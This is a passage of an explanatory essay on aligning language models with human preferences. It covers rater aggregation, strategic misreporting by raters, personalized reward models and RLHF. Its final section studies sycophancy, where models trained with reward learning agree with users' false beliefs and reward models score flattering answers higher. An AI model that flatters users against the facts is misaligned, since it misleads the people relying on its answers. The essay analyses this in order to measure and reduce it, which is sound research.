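Anthropic's Constitutional AI trains a model on written principles, called a constitution. According to Conitzer and colleagues, the model revises its own answers to fit the principles, and then a language model compares pairs of answers against them. Those comparisons train the reward model, so the wording of the constitution partly replaces the raters' choices used in ordinary RLHF.

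In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on them, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that this model performed as well as or better than one trained on the company's own constitution. Public input evidently doesn't have to make a model worse, but benchmarks can't measure whether the people who voted would have recognized their views in the model's answers.

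The same year, Meta tried a deliberative poll, which records participants' opinions before and after they discuss the issues. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), 393 Americans considered 17 proposals about chatbots, including six on whether a chatbot should be consistent or adapt to its user. Such a poll takes longer than collecting clicks, but it lets people hear objections before their opinions count.

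OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the views of about 1,000 people with the Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company's models should behave. The participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third of the participants in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each person ranked four responses per prompt for 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings. OpenAI chose prompts on which the best answer might be subjective, and designed three of the four responses to reflect different realistic opinions. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to the Spec.

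Participants agreed with that model about 80% of the time. They disagreed with it mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a reasoning model turned these disagreements into proposed changes, and the company's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and set the rest aside. OpenAI didn't check the final proposals with the participants, and the publication reports no test of how the changes affected a model.

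The 80% figure is weak evidence about contested matters because OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as helping to keep humanity in control of how AI behavior is shaped. But the company picks the prompts and makes the final decision, so the process is closer to consultation than control, though consultation can still improve a document.

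The 2026 experiment by Anthis and colleagues asked people to judge the procedure itself, though for AI policy rather than for training reward models. Each of 746 participants tried three ways of dividing an AI safety budget. They argued directly with four AI agents playing other people, had an agent interview them and argue for them, and gave an interview to a single AI system that wrote the budget alone. Most preferred to take part themselves. But having an agent argue for them closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. Because the other parties were simulated, nobody lost an argument to a real opponent, which is when a procedure's fairness matters most.

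### How the raters change the model

Who rates the responses would matter less if different raters produced the same model. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to gender-related prompts, all from a model without safety filtering, on a five-point scale for five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. Raters of the same response disagreed in about 85% of cases. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

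The researchers then used direct preference optimization to train seven language models on one group's ratings at a time. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White raters' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black raters'. A plausible reason is that training has less to correct when raters already find the responses acceptable.

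These effects are modest compared with those of a more technical decision, how to handle disagreement among raters. Ali and colleagues also trained models on everyone's toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in five different ways.

| What training used | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| The first rater's rating | −0.146 |
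| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Part of this may be due to the amount of data, since each response had about three ratings and keeping them all gives about three times as many training examples. Requiring unanimity, by contrast, throws out most of the responses. But averaging, like majority voting, leaves one label per response, and it did nearly as well as keeping every rating. This suggests that majority voting discards useful information about how strongly the outvoted raters objected.

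The table doesn't measure fairness. GPT-4o mini rated the toxicity of the trained models' answers, and although it agreed with human experts 85% of the time, it applies one standard to a quality that men and women rate differently. A lower score doesn't show whose standard the model now meets. Quotas for each group wouldn't solve this problem either, because members of the same group often disagreed. Agreement on toxicity within the groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance.

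### When optimization magnifies a lead

Even when raters are chosen fairly, the resulting model can be lopsided. Halpern and colleagues call it "preference collapse" when strong optimization concentrates a policy on a few high-scoring responses and amplifies majority views. In the student grant example, an 80–20 split among raters became near-certainty at β = 5. A narrower majority requires stronger optimization to produce the same effect. If π_base gives two responses equal probability, a 60–40 split becomes 88–12 at β = 5 and 98–2 at β = 10.

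The effect is stronger when the base model already favors the majority's response. If it gives that response 90% of the probability, the odds start at 9 to 1. An 80–20 split among raters multiplies those odds by 4, even at β = 1, so the minority's response appears less than 3% of the time.

One remedy is to change the penalty. If developers replace the KL term with a bonus for entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability, the best policy becomes

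π(y) ∝ exp(βr(y)).

The base model's leaning no longer affects the policy, which matches the raters' split exactly when there are two responses and β = 1. Halpern and colleagues instead fit several reward models whose combined votes reproduce the observed disagreement. A chatbot can then pick one of them at random for each answer. Across many users, minority views still appear, but a person who asks once about a contested matter gets an answer reflecting just one of the models.

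Defenders of ordinary reward learning can reply that Borda's rule favors broad acceptance, so optimization may amplify a compromise. The college example supports this, but only under certain conditions. Here are the policies at β = 5 if the base model gives every available response the same probability.

| Training data | A: students pay | B: state pays | C: both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw comparisons of A, B and C | 3% | under 0.1% | 97% |
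| Majority labels for A, B and C | almost 100% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Raw comparisons of A and B only | 55% | 45% | not offered |

If developers train on raw comparisons, the policy ends up giving only the answer that sets out both cases. The same raters produce a one-sided model if developers take majority votes first, and they can't produce the compromise if nobody wrote it. So the objection about minorities is much stronger against majority labels than against aggregation in general. But even Borda count fails the students who depend on the grant.

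A shared model at least doesn't sort users into camps by giving each camp its own answers. Its particular danger is that it gives millions of people the same view of a question on which they disagree.

### Burying the compromise

All of this assumes that raters report what they think. In the college example, the 51% who prefer A have a reason to misreport. Borda picks C, the compromise, because everyone ranks it above B. If the whole majority falsely ranks B above C, A wins 51% of its comparisons on average, B wins 50% and C wins 49%, so Borda picks the majority's favorite instead.

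A lone rater can't do this, because more than 47% of all raters would have to lie, which is over nine in ten members of the majority. Pooled comparisons are therefore fairly safe against individuals when the margin is this wide, but much less safe against an organized group.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study the problem for methods that fit a reward to each rater and then combine the rewards. Rater i's utility is again a weighted sum of known features, θ_i · φ(y). Every rater gets a fixed set of comparisons. Honest raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with their true weights, and strategic raters choose as if they had other weights. A method is strategyproof if, for every rater, whatever the others report,

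expected true utility after an honest report ≥ expected true utility after any misreport.

The utility is what the rater gets from the final policy. Raters in this model don't care about the scores for their own sake.

Suppose two raters judge responses by detail and warmth. Rater 1 cares only about detail and rater 2 only about warmth, each with a weight of 1.

| Response | Detail | Warmth | True total | Total if rater 1 lies |
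|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| b | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A method that maximizes total utility should pick *a*, which is worth 0.5 to each rater. But if rater 1 pretends to dislike warmth by reporting a weight of −1 for it, *a* appears to be worth nothing to rater 1, and the method picks *b*. Rater 1 gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, and rater 2 gets nothing. The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF if rater 2 gives both features a weight of 0.5. Rater 1 then appears to be the worst off under *a*, so the method picks *b*.

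A feature that nobody cares about makes much greater damage possible. For example, 100 raters might each give detail a weight of 0.01, while one more values only warmth, with a weight of 1. Response *a* has 0.99 units of detail and nothing else. Response *b* has 0.1 units of warmth and 0.995 units of formality, but all 101 raters are indifferent to formality. The true totals are 0.99 for *a* and 0.1 for *b*.

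The last rater can't win by exaggerating a love of warmth, because the method caps weights at 1 and *b* has so little warmth. But this rater can fake a weight of 1 on formality by choosing the more formal response more consistently. Response *b* then appears to be worth 0.995, just enough to beat *a*, and the true total falls by about 90%. With less warmth in *b*, the loss can get arbitrarily close to 100%.

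The construction needs 100 people who barely care and one who can claim to care a great deal. If all raters' weights had to have the same overall size, as in Ge and colleagues' theorem on identifying welfare, the 100 would easily outvote the liar. But this requirement wouldn't remove the incentive to lie. In the two-rater example, shrinking rater 1's false weights to the required size still leaves *b* ahead of *a*, with a total of 0.53 to 0.5.

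### The price of strategyproofness

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, any method that makes honest reporting the best strategy for every rater has a severe drawback. Their proof uses a theorem from the 1970s by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite. If three or more options can win, a voting rule without randomness that no voter can ever manipulate must be a dictatorship.

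To apply it, Kleine Buening and colleagues turn any election into a reward learning problem. Each candidate becomes a response with its own feature. A rater's favorite is worth 1, the second choice is worth just under 1, and everything else is worth almost nothing. If the training method were strategyproof, the voting rule built from it would be too. So a strategyproof method must either follow a single rater or never choose among more than two responses.

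Both possibilities can produce very bad choices. Suppose there are 100 raters and the method follows the first. That rater likes *a* best and *b* almost as much, while the other 99 like *b* best and get almost nothing from *a*. The method picks *a*, for a total value of about 1, although *b* would give nearly 100. A method that always picks from the same two responses fails when everyone finds both nearly worthless.

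Randomness doesn't help in the worst case. A later theorem of Gibbard's shows that a strategyproof lottery must be a mixture of dictatorships and rules confined to two options. Suppose each of 100 raters has a different favorite, but all share the same second choice. That second choice is worth nearly 100 in total, and each favorite is worth about 1. Following a random rater always picks somebody's favorite, and if there are enough other responses, rules confined to two options will hardly ever pick the shared choice.

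With k raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best attainable welfare. If utilities are never negative, following a randomly drawn rater achieves this guarantee, because each rater has a 1/k chance of getting a response they like at least as much as the best overall one. This is a worst-case bound, so it doesn't mean that a real model with 100 raters would lose 99% of its value. But the worst case arises in an ordinary situation, when there is a compromise that everybody likes nearly as much as their own favorite. Finding such compromises is a large part of what people want from aggregation.

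### Replacing the average with a median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that avoids the bound by making additional assumptions. It fits weights to each rater separately and estimates the uncertainty in those weights. For each feature, it then takes the median weight across raters instead of the average. They call the method pessimistic because it chooses the policy that does best under the least favorable medians consistent with the uncertainty.

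A median is hard to manipulate. If five raters give length the weights −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, the median is 1 and the average is 0.6. If the last rater reports 300 instead of 3, the average rises to 60 but the median stays at 1. That rater can move the median only by reporting a weight below 1, which lowers it further from the 3 they actually want.

This makes honesty optimal only if the policy can set every feature independently of the others. The best policy then pushes each feature as far up or down as it can, according to the sign of its median weight. In effect, raters take a majority vote on whether to have more or less of each feature, and nobody gains by voting against their own preference. The features of real responses aren't fully independent, since adding detail usually adds length. The two raters in the example conflicted because they had to choose between two fixed combinations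 of features. If the policy could combine 0.75 of detail with 0.5 of warmth, rater 1 would have no reason to lie.

Honesty is also only approximately optimal, because the method estimates the weights from a limited number of choices. With d features and n comparisons per rater, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), provided the comparisons test all the features well. With k raters, the bound on lost welfare has two parts, one proportional to √(d/k) and one to k√(d/n). More raters reduce the first part but increase the second. With ten times as many raters, a developer needs 100 times as many comparisons from each to keep the second part the same. OpenAI's participants each ranked four responses to at most 20 prompts, which gives at most 120 pairs per participant.

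The claim that the policy approaches the best average welfare as raters and comparisons increase has a further problem. The proof assumes that the median and average weights converge to the same value in any population without too many extreme raters. This is true if opinions are spread symmetrically around the average, but not if they are lopsided. In the grant example, the median rater values the grant information at 1 less than the alternative, while raters on average value it at 1.2 more. Adding raters only makes the median more reliably negative. To protect against people who pretend to have an intense need, the repair also ignores people who really have one.

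Other researchers have proposed payments that reward honest reports, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider these often impractical.

### Do raters actually do this?

The theorems show that raters can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues did not measure how often raters try this, so the size of the problem in real training data remains uncertain.

The simulations by Anthis and colleagues come closer to testing behavior, though with AI agents in place of raters. In 5,947 discussions, agents divided a budget on behalf of simulated people, who gave them randomly varied instructions. The researchers measured influence by how closely the final budget matched what each simulated person wanted. Agents had more influence when told to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents told to exaggerate their numbers had more influence than those told to give none, but less than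 those told to state the true numbers. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least, so people with equal standing in such a process could have unequal power because different models represent them.

Raters' motives probably differ greatly between settings. A contractor paid by the task has little to gain from tilting a model's politics and rarely knows which comparisons will matter. An advocacy group in a public process on a contested matter has a clear motive, and if the developer has published the rule, the group also knows what to exploit. A developer could measure how motive affects answers by telling a random half of the raters that their answers will train a widely used model, and then comparing the two halves.

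## How does a reward model learn one person's preferences?

Raters who misreport their preferences are trying to change a result that other people share. If developers learn a separate reward for each user and let it affect only that user's answers, nobody gains much by lying, and developers don't have to choose between aggregation rules such as Borda and maximin. Personalization therefore seems to avoid most of the problems of aggregation, but how well it works depends on how much a model can learn from the little information most people provide.

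### Why an average may fit nobody

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that a single reward serves an average user who may not exist. If 60% of raters want direct answers and 40% want careful caveats, the model learns to be direct, which suits the 40% badly. Someone who is also in the minority on formality and length gets answers that suit them badly in all three respects.

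The effect grows quickly with the number of choices. If ten matters of style each split users 60 to 40, independently of one another, a model that always sides with the majority suits just 0.6% of users on all ten. The average user still gets their preference on six of them.

Gârbacea's stronger claim, about minorities, is that personalization is a Pareto improvement, meaning that some people gain and nobody loses. In the grant example, an assistant could mention the Pell Grant only to the students who need it. Developers wouldn't have to weigh one student's need against another's convenience. The claim is plausible as long as an answer affects only the person who reads it. Gârbacea would keep factual accuracy and safety the same for everyone.

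Gârbacea also responds to the objection that users already seem satisfied, arguing that they have nothing to compare their assistant with and that high average satisfaction can hide groups who are badly served. On cost, Gârbacea points to adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a shared model. A system called S-LoRA can serve thousands of them from a single graphics processor. This addresses the cost of running personalized models but not of training them. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) consider it infeasible to train a policy for each user by reinforcement learning at scale.

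As for data, Gârbacea cites methods that adapt to a person from a few examples, and gains of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized writing and classification tasks. The last objection is that preferences are too unstable to learn. Gârbacea answers that some, such as communication style, are fairly stable, while others rightly change with the situation, so models should treat the two differently. This is reasonable, but it makes the data problem worse, because a model that has to follow someone across moods and tasks needs more comparisons from that person than one that learns a fixed taste.

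### Four ways to represent a user

One person makes too few choices to train a whole reward model. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off between bias and variance. A shared model is biased because it ignores the differences between people, while a model fitted to a handful of choices varies too much with chance. The paper's method uses everyone's choices to learn which features of a response matter, then learns a short list of weights on those features for each person. For a new user, only the weights need fitting. The mathematical guarantee assumes that the original users differ enough to cover every dimension of taste.

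Most later methods divide the work similarly. Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats a person's tastes as a hidden variable z. An encoder network maps some of the user's comparisons to a probability distribution over z. A second network then scores responses with r(x, y, z), where x is the prompt and y the response. Training adjusts both networks to make users' recorded choices probable, with a KL penalty that keeps the distribution over z close to a standard one. A new user requires no further training, because the encoder needs only a few of that person's comparisons.

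Low-rank methods write the reward as a weighted sum of shared components,

r_u(x, y) = sum over k of w_uk · φ_k(x, y).

The model learns the components φ_k from everyone's data and gives user u one weight w_uk for each. Nobody names the components in advance, so they may not match a recognizable trait such as "warmth." LoRe, a method from 2025, requires a user's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, so with a single component it can't represent two people who want opposite things. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. On artificial users with conflicting tastes, one component with positive or negative weights predicted 89% of choices, compared with 51% for LoRe.

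Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, keep the weighted sum but look for a good place to start. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, learns initial weights w₀ from which a single training step on a few comparisons should produce a good fit:

w_u = w₀ − α · (gradient of user u's loss at w₀),

where α is the step size. During training, every user plays the part of a newcomer. The method takes the step using 10% of the person's training data, checks the result on the other 90%, and uses the errors to improve both w₀ and the components. Users with large errors count for more, so that the start doesn't suit only typical people.

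In the simplest approach, developers put a description of the user, or some of the user's past choices, into the prompt and leave the model's weights unchanged. Users can read and correct a written profile, which they can't do with a list of weights.

| Method | Data for the shared part | Stored for each user | Treatment of a new user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent variable | Comparisons linked to users | Past comparisons or the inferred z | Encoder reads a few comparisons |
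| Weighted sum | Comparisons linked to users | One weight per component | Fit the weights, keep the components |
| Meta-learned start | Comparisons linked to users | One weight per component | Take one or a few steps from w₀ |
| Profile in the prompt | None beyond an existing model | Text | Add the text to the prompt |

### Two weights and three comparisons

Suppose a reward has two components, detail and warmth, and the starting weights are 1 for detail and 0 for warmth because most users like detailed answers. A new user makes three choices. Let Δ be the preferred response's components minus the rejected one's, and p the probability that the current weights give to the user's choice. For the Bradley–Terry loss, each training step is then

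w ← w + α · sum over the comparisons of (1 − p) · Δ.

Choices that the model finds surprising therefore move the weights most. With α = 0.5, two steps change the predictions as follows.

| The preferred response was | p at the start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit less detailed, equally warm | 27% | 43% | 56% |
| 1 unit less detailed, 1 unit warmer | 27% | 59% | 77% |
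| equally detailed, 1 unit warmer | 50% | 65% | 73% |

In the first step, the weight on detail falls by 0.5 × (0.73 + 0.73), from 1 to 0.27, and the weight on warmth rises by 0.5 × (0.73 + 0.50), from 0 to 0.62. The model still wrongly predicts that this user will prefer the more detailed answer in the first comparison. After the second step, the weights are −0.22 and 1.00, and all three predictions are right.

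It's hard to say when to stop adjusting the weights, because the three choices are consistent with one another and, as with unanimous labels, no finite weights fit best. Each choice also has a large effect on the weights. If the user had chosen the other response in the first comparison, perhaps by mistake, the same two steps would have left the weight on detail at 0.66 instead of −0.22.

One remedy is to track the uncertainty. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) infers a probability distribution over a user's weights and uses its average to blend several specialized models into one. In simulations, the method's 90% intervals contained the true weights 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons. However, the simulated users chose exactly as the method assumes, which real people may not do.

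Before the first comparison, a new user gets whatever w₀ produces. In the grant example, a student who needs the money could start with an assistant that doesn't mention the grant, and never know to ask about it. Someone still has to choose a rule for setting the default, so personalization doesn't remove the aggregation problem for users the model has little or no data on.

### How much do personal weights add?

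The usual test hides some of a user's comparisons from the reward model and counts how often it predicts the user's choices. Cai and colleagues ran this test on PRISM, a public dataset of people from 75 countries talking to chatbots and rating the answers. They kept 1,287 users with an average of six conversations each. They also used 40 people's ratings of Reddit post summaries, limiting the training data to 100 or 150 comparisons per person.

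| Reward model | PRISM | Reddit summaries, 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| One shared Bradley–Terry model | 64.4% | 67.8% |
| Variational preference learning | 64.3% | 67.6% |
| LoRe | 63.0% | 68.3% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 65.3% | 69.6% |

Meta Reward Modeling performed best on both datasets, and the improvement held up over 20 random splits. But on PRISM the improvement was less than one extra correct prediction per hundred, and the other personalized methods in the table did no better than a model without personalization.

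Cai and colleagues also looked at the tenth of PRISM users for whom each method did worst. Even Meta Reward Modeling predicted only about 38% of their choices, which is worse than random guessing. Much of this may be chance, because selecting the lowest scores picks out users whose results were low by bad luck. If a model were 65% accurate for every user and each user had 15 test comparisons, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 43%.

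Eldagla and colleagues tested this more directly by splitting each user's weights into a part common to everyone and a personal deviation, then setting the deviations to zero. They used 200 people, with a median of 225 comparisons each, from Community Alignment, a dataset with far more comparisons per person. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Restricting the test to the people with the most data made no difference. For new users, personal weights fitted to five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and weights fitted to as many as 50 never beat the shared weights.

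This null result could mean that the method can't find individual preferences. To check, Eldagla and colleagues planted artificial preferences in PRISM, giving two groups of users opposite tastes. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the method can detect strong differences of the kind it looks for. It could still miss weaker ones, or ones that aren't a direction in the reward model's internal representation.

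Eldagla and colleagues also cast doubt on some earlier successes. In LoRe's released code, preferred responses appeared as ordinary text and rejected ones as bracketed lists, so a model could identify the preferred response by its punctuation. When they fixed this, accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses lists of points that each user would want covered, rather than relying on people's clicks. The lists accompany 2,830 questions from different users on arts, lifestyle and society. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered the points and one that deliberately avoided them. Human raters gave the answers that covered the points about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's wishes and the others about 1.5, although both kinds scored well on accuracy and relevance.

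The most accurate reward model scored 75.94%, which Ma and colleagues present as evidence that current models struggle with personalization. However, the models saw nothing about the user in the main test, so the figure measures how often a generally good answer is also the one a particular person wants. The preferred answers also scored slightly higher on general helpfulness, at about 4.9 against 4.4, which may have made them easier to identify.

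Ma and colleagues found that the reward models became less accurate when given a list of the user's earlier questions. They then trained a separate model to turn that history into a list of what the user would likely want for the current question. This restored the lost accuracy and often raised it above the original level. Past questions therefore seem to help only after a model has inferred what they imply for the current one.

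### Accurate scores, unchanged answers

A user never sees the reward model's scores, only the answers. Since training a policy for each person is so expensive, Rezk and colleagues studied a cheaper way to connect the two, called reward-guided decoding. While the language model writes, each candidate for the next token (a word or part of one) gets the score

log π(token) + λ · r_u(token),

and the highest score wins. Here π is the shared language model, r_u is the user's reward for the text so far with that token added, and λ sets how strongly the reward steers the writing.

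Rezk and colleagues measured how often this combined score still ranks a user's preferred response above the rejected one, which they called policy accuracy. On a dataset of summaries with simple differences in style, methods' rankings by reward-model accuracy and by policy accuracy were only weakly correlated, with a Kendall's τ between 0.08 and 0.31, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. LoRe's accuracy, however, was similar on both measures, at 83% for the reward model and 81% for the policy. On PRISM, every personalized reward model was less accurate than a shared one.

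Ranking existing responses is different from writing a good new one. To test writing, Rezk and colleagues had a model write titles for researchers' abstracts and scored each title by how many words it shared with the researcher's own. These are the results for a language model with 7 billion parameters.

| Method | Reward-model accuracy | Word overlap with the author's title |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model or examples | – | 45.5 |
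| Shared reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| LoRe, alternative training | 85.0% | 41.1 |
| Variational preference learning | 43.6% | 37.6 |
| Random examples from the user in the prompt | – | 47.4 |
| Most relevant examples in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

Two reward models led to equally good titles despite differing by almost 20 points in accuracy, while title quality differed considerably between two equally accurate models. Putting a few well-chosen examples in the prompt worked better than any of the reward models, but only with larger language models. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the examples did not increase the overlap.

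Earlier work missed this partly because its tests were circular. Researchers steered a language model with a reward model, then used the same reward model to judge whether the answers had improved. When Rezk and colleagues repeated this procedure, one reward model rated the titles it had guided above the unguided ones in 99.8% of cases, even though the guided titles overlapped slightly less with what the authors had written.

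These experiments show that accuracy on held-out comparisons is not enough to recommend a method, though personal rewards may still be able to change behavior. Reward-guided decoding uses scores for unfinished text, which many reward models were not trained to score, and a policy trained on the same rewards might do better. Word overlap is also a narrow measure, since an author could be just as happy with a title in different words.

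Ma and colleagues are more optimistic about their own benchmark. They ranked six reward models by accuracy and by how well a small language model answered with each one's help. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.26 when the reward model picked the best of 16 answers and 0.37 when it guided training. Both figures are higher than for two older benchmarks, but with only six models, correlations this large could easily arise by chance.

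Personalization may also help some users much more than others. *UXBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of longer conversations, compares answers that use a person's profile with answers that don't. Expressive users preferred the personalized answer 62.8% of the time and critical users 61.3%. Silent users, who rarely give feedback, preferred it only 39.5% of the time, so the profile seems to have made answers worse for them. This complicates the argument that personalization would most help people whom the average ignores, because some of them may also seldom tell a chatbot what they want.

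### From matters of taste to contested values

Most of this evidence concerns things like the length of a summary or the wording of a title. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tests its method on three widely used benchmarks. Two build artificial users who care about different aspects of response quality, and the third simulates users by mixing existing reward models, so none records the convictions of real people.

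Even in PRISM, which asked many participants to discuss values or controversial subjects, people seldom cited values when explaining their preferences. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found that 11.4% of explanations mentioned agreement with the user's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factual accuracy. The share mentioning values didn't rise steadily as the two responses diverged in the values they expressed, and it was 10.4% in the quarter of pairs that differed most.

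A reward model that predicts a person's choices in PRISM has therefore mostly learned which answers that person finds useful. The comparisons may contain little information about people's values, so the failure to find personal weights doesn't show that those values are alike or impossible to learn.

Even a clear preference may not show which value is behind it. Yao and colleagues describe two participants, one from Singapore and one from China, who both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The first cared mainly about accuracy, and the second about public safety and order. A reward model trained on this choice alone would treat them the same, although they might well disagree about publishing an accurate report that could cause unrest.

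Developers can ask people about their values directly, as Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) did in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*. They had 959 people in the United States fill in a 57-item questionnaire that measures 19 values, such as achievement, security and tolerance. From the results, they chose 152 varied profiles. A language model wrote 1,501 requests for advice in which two values conflict. For each request, the method multiplies how important each value is to the user by how relevant it is to the request, then tells the model to favor the two values with the highest products.

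A second language model then rated how strongly each answer expressed the relevant values. Without personalization, the rank correlation between these ratings and the user's own priorities was 0.13. Adding the user's age, gender, politics and ethnicity left it at 0.13, while the full profile raised it to 0.29 and the selected values to 0.37. Combining the selected values with adapters trained to express them raised it to 0.52, but the rated quality of the reasoning fell from 4.0 to 3.4 out of 5.

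Human readers saw a much smaller change, rating the presence of the selected values at 4.62 out of 6 in answers written with the selected-values prompt and 4.44 in ordinary answers. The study shows that a model can follow a value profile to some extent, which is a necessary first step, but it didn't test whether people preferred advice that fitted their profile or were better off for taking it. Yao and colleagues also found that general questionnaires only weakly predict which values people put first in a concrete situation, so an answer that follows someone's profile may not reflect their priorities in that situation.

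In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested a cruder kind of personalization by telling four models which country the user came from. They compared the models' answers to 101 questions based on the World Values Survey with the answers of people in that country. Three of the four models matched those people's answers most closely when asked to forecast them. Asking the models to adapt to a user from the country worked less well or less reliably. As with reward-model accuracy, a model's ability to predict a view doesn't guarantee that its own answers will reflect it.

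In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's experiment, people who put power, status, achievement or wealth first were the hardest to serve. Personalized answers fit their priorities much better than the ordinary model's answers did, but still not as well as they fit the priorities of people who put care for others first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect the reason is the model's cautious, prosocial defaults, which come from the shared training that personalization was supposed to correct.

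## Does fitting the model to each user polarize or manipulate people?

Personalization may already work well enough to worry about, even though personal reward models predict people's choices only slightly better than a shared one does. A short profile in the prompt can also fit a chatbot to its user, and many chatbots build such a profile from past conversations, using a feature called memory.

The worry about such profiles combines four claims that need different evidence: that the model agrees with the user more, that the user then sees fewer views, that the user's attitudes become more extreme, and that the profile makes it easier to persuade the user. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, someone could get agreeable answers every day for a year without changing their opinions.

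### Why reward training produces agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or balance. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes it worse. They consider prompts in which the user signals a false belief, and let A(y) be 1 if response y endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. The trained policy multiplies each response's old probability by exp(βr(y)), up to a constant, and it follows that

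change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A(y), exp(βr(y))) / Z.

The covariance and Z, the average of exp(βr(y)), are both taken over the base model's responses. A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, so training increases agreement exactly when responses that endorse the false belief get a larger average weight than responses that correct it. When β is small, comparing the average scores of the two kinds of response is enough.

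Suppose a student wrongly believes that the Pell Grant is a loan, and the base model agrees 20% of the time. If agreeing responses all score 1 point higher than corrections and β = 1, training raises the rate to 40%. If corrections score 1 point higher, the rate falls to 8%. A base model that never agreed would stay at zero either way, because training only reweights responses it already gives.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor answers that agree with a user who is wrong. They took factual questions and added either a user's wrong guess or a challenge to a correct answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common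 on prompts like these and rarer on the rest.

Human raters may teach reward models to flatter, but the evidence is mixed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how agreeable the responses in three public datasets were. In HH-RLHF, raters preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where website visitors vote between two models' answers, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment. Ties were the most common result in all three, and much of the preference for agreement involved claims that deserved it. But on invalid moral claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. How much flattery a reward model learns may therefore depend heavily on where its comparisons come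 from.

Replacing raters with written criteria doesn't necessarily prevent sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading rubrics for 20 attractive values, such as empathy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong." A small model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases when trained on rubrics that stressed these values, and in 36.9% when trained on rubrics that stressed their opposites. The researchers picked values likely to show the effect, so these figures demonstrate a mechanism but are weak evidence of how common it is.

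Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. People tend to favor answers that match their own beliefs. In pooled data, raters who know that the grant isn't a loan can outweigh the student who thinks it is, but a reward fitted to that student alone uses no one else's ratings. Shapira and colleagues didn't test the conjecture, but if it is right, the bias should be worst in personal rewards.

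They also propose a repair, which is to subtract a penalty from the score of every response that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = (1/β) · ln(m₁/m₀),

where m₁ is the average of exp(βr(y)) over agreeing responses and m₀ the average over correcting ones. If m₁ is no larger than m₀, no penalty is necessary. In the student's case λ is 1, and the rate of agreement goes back to 20%. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build because a soft endorsement can look like neutrality. It also needs someone to say which beliefs are false. Nobody can supply that for the question whether the state should pay for college, so the repair protects facts and leaves contested matters as they were.

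### What a profile adds

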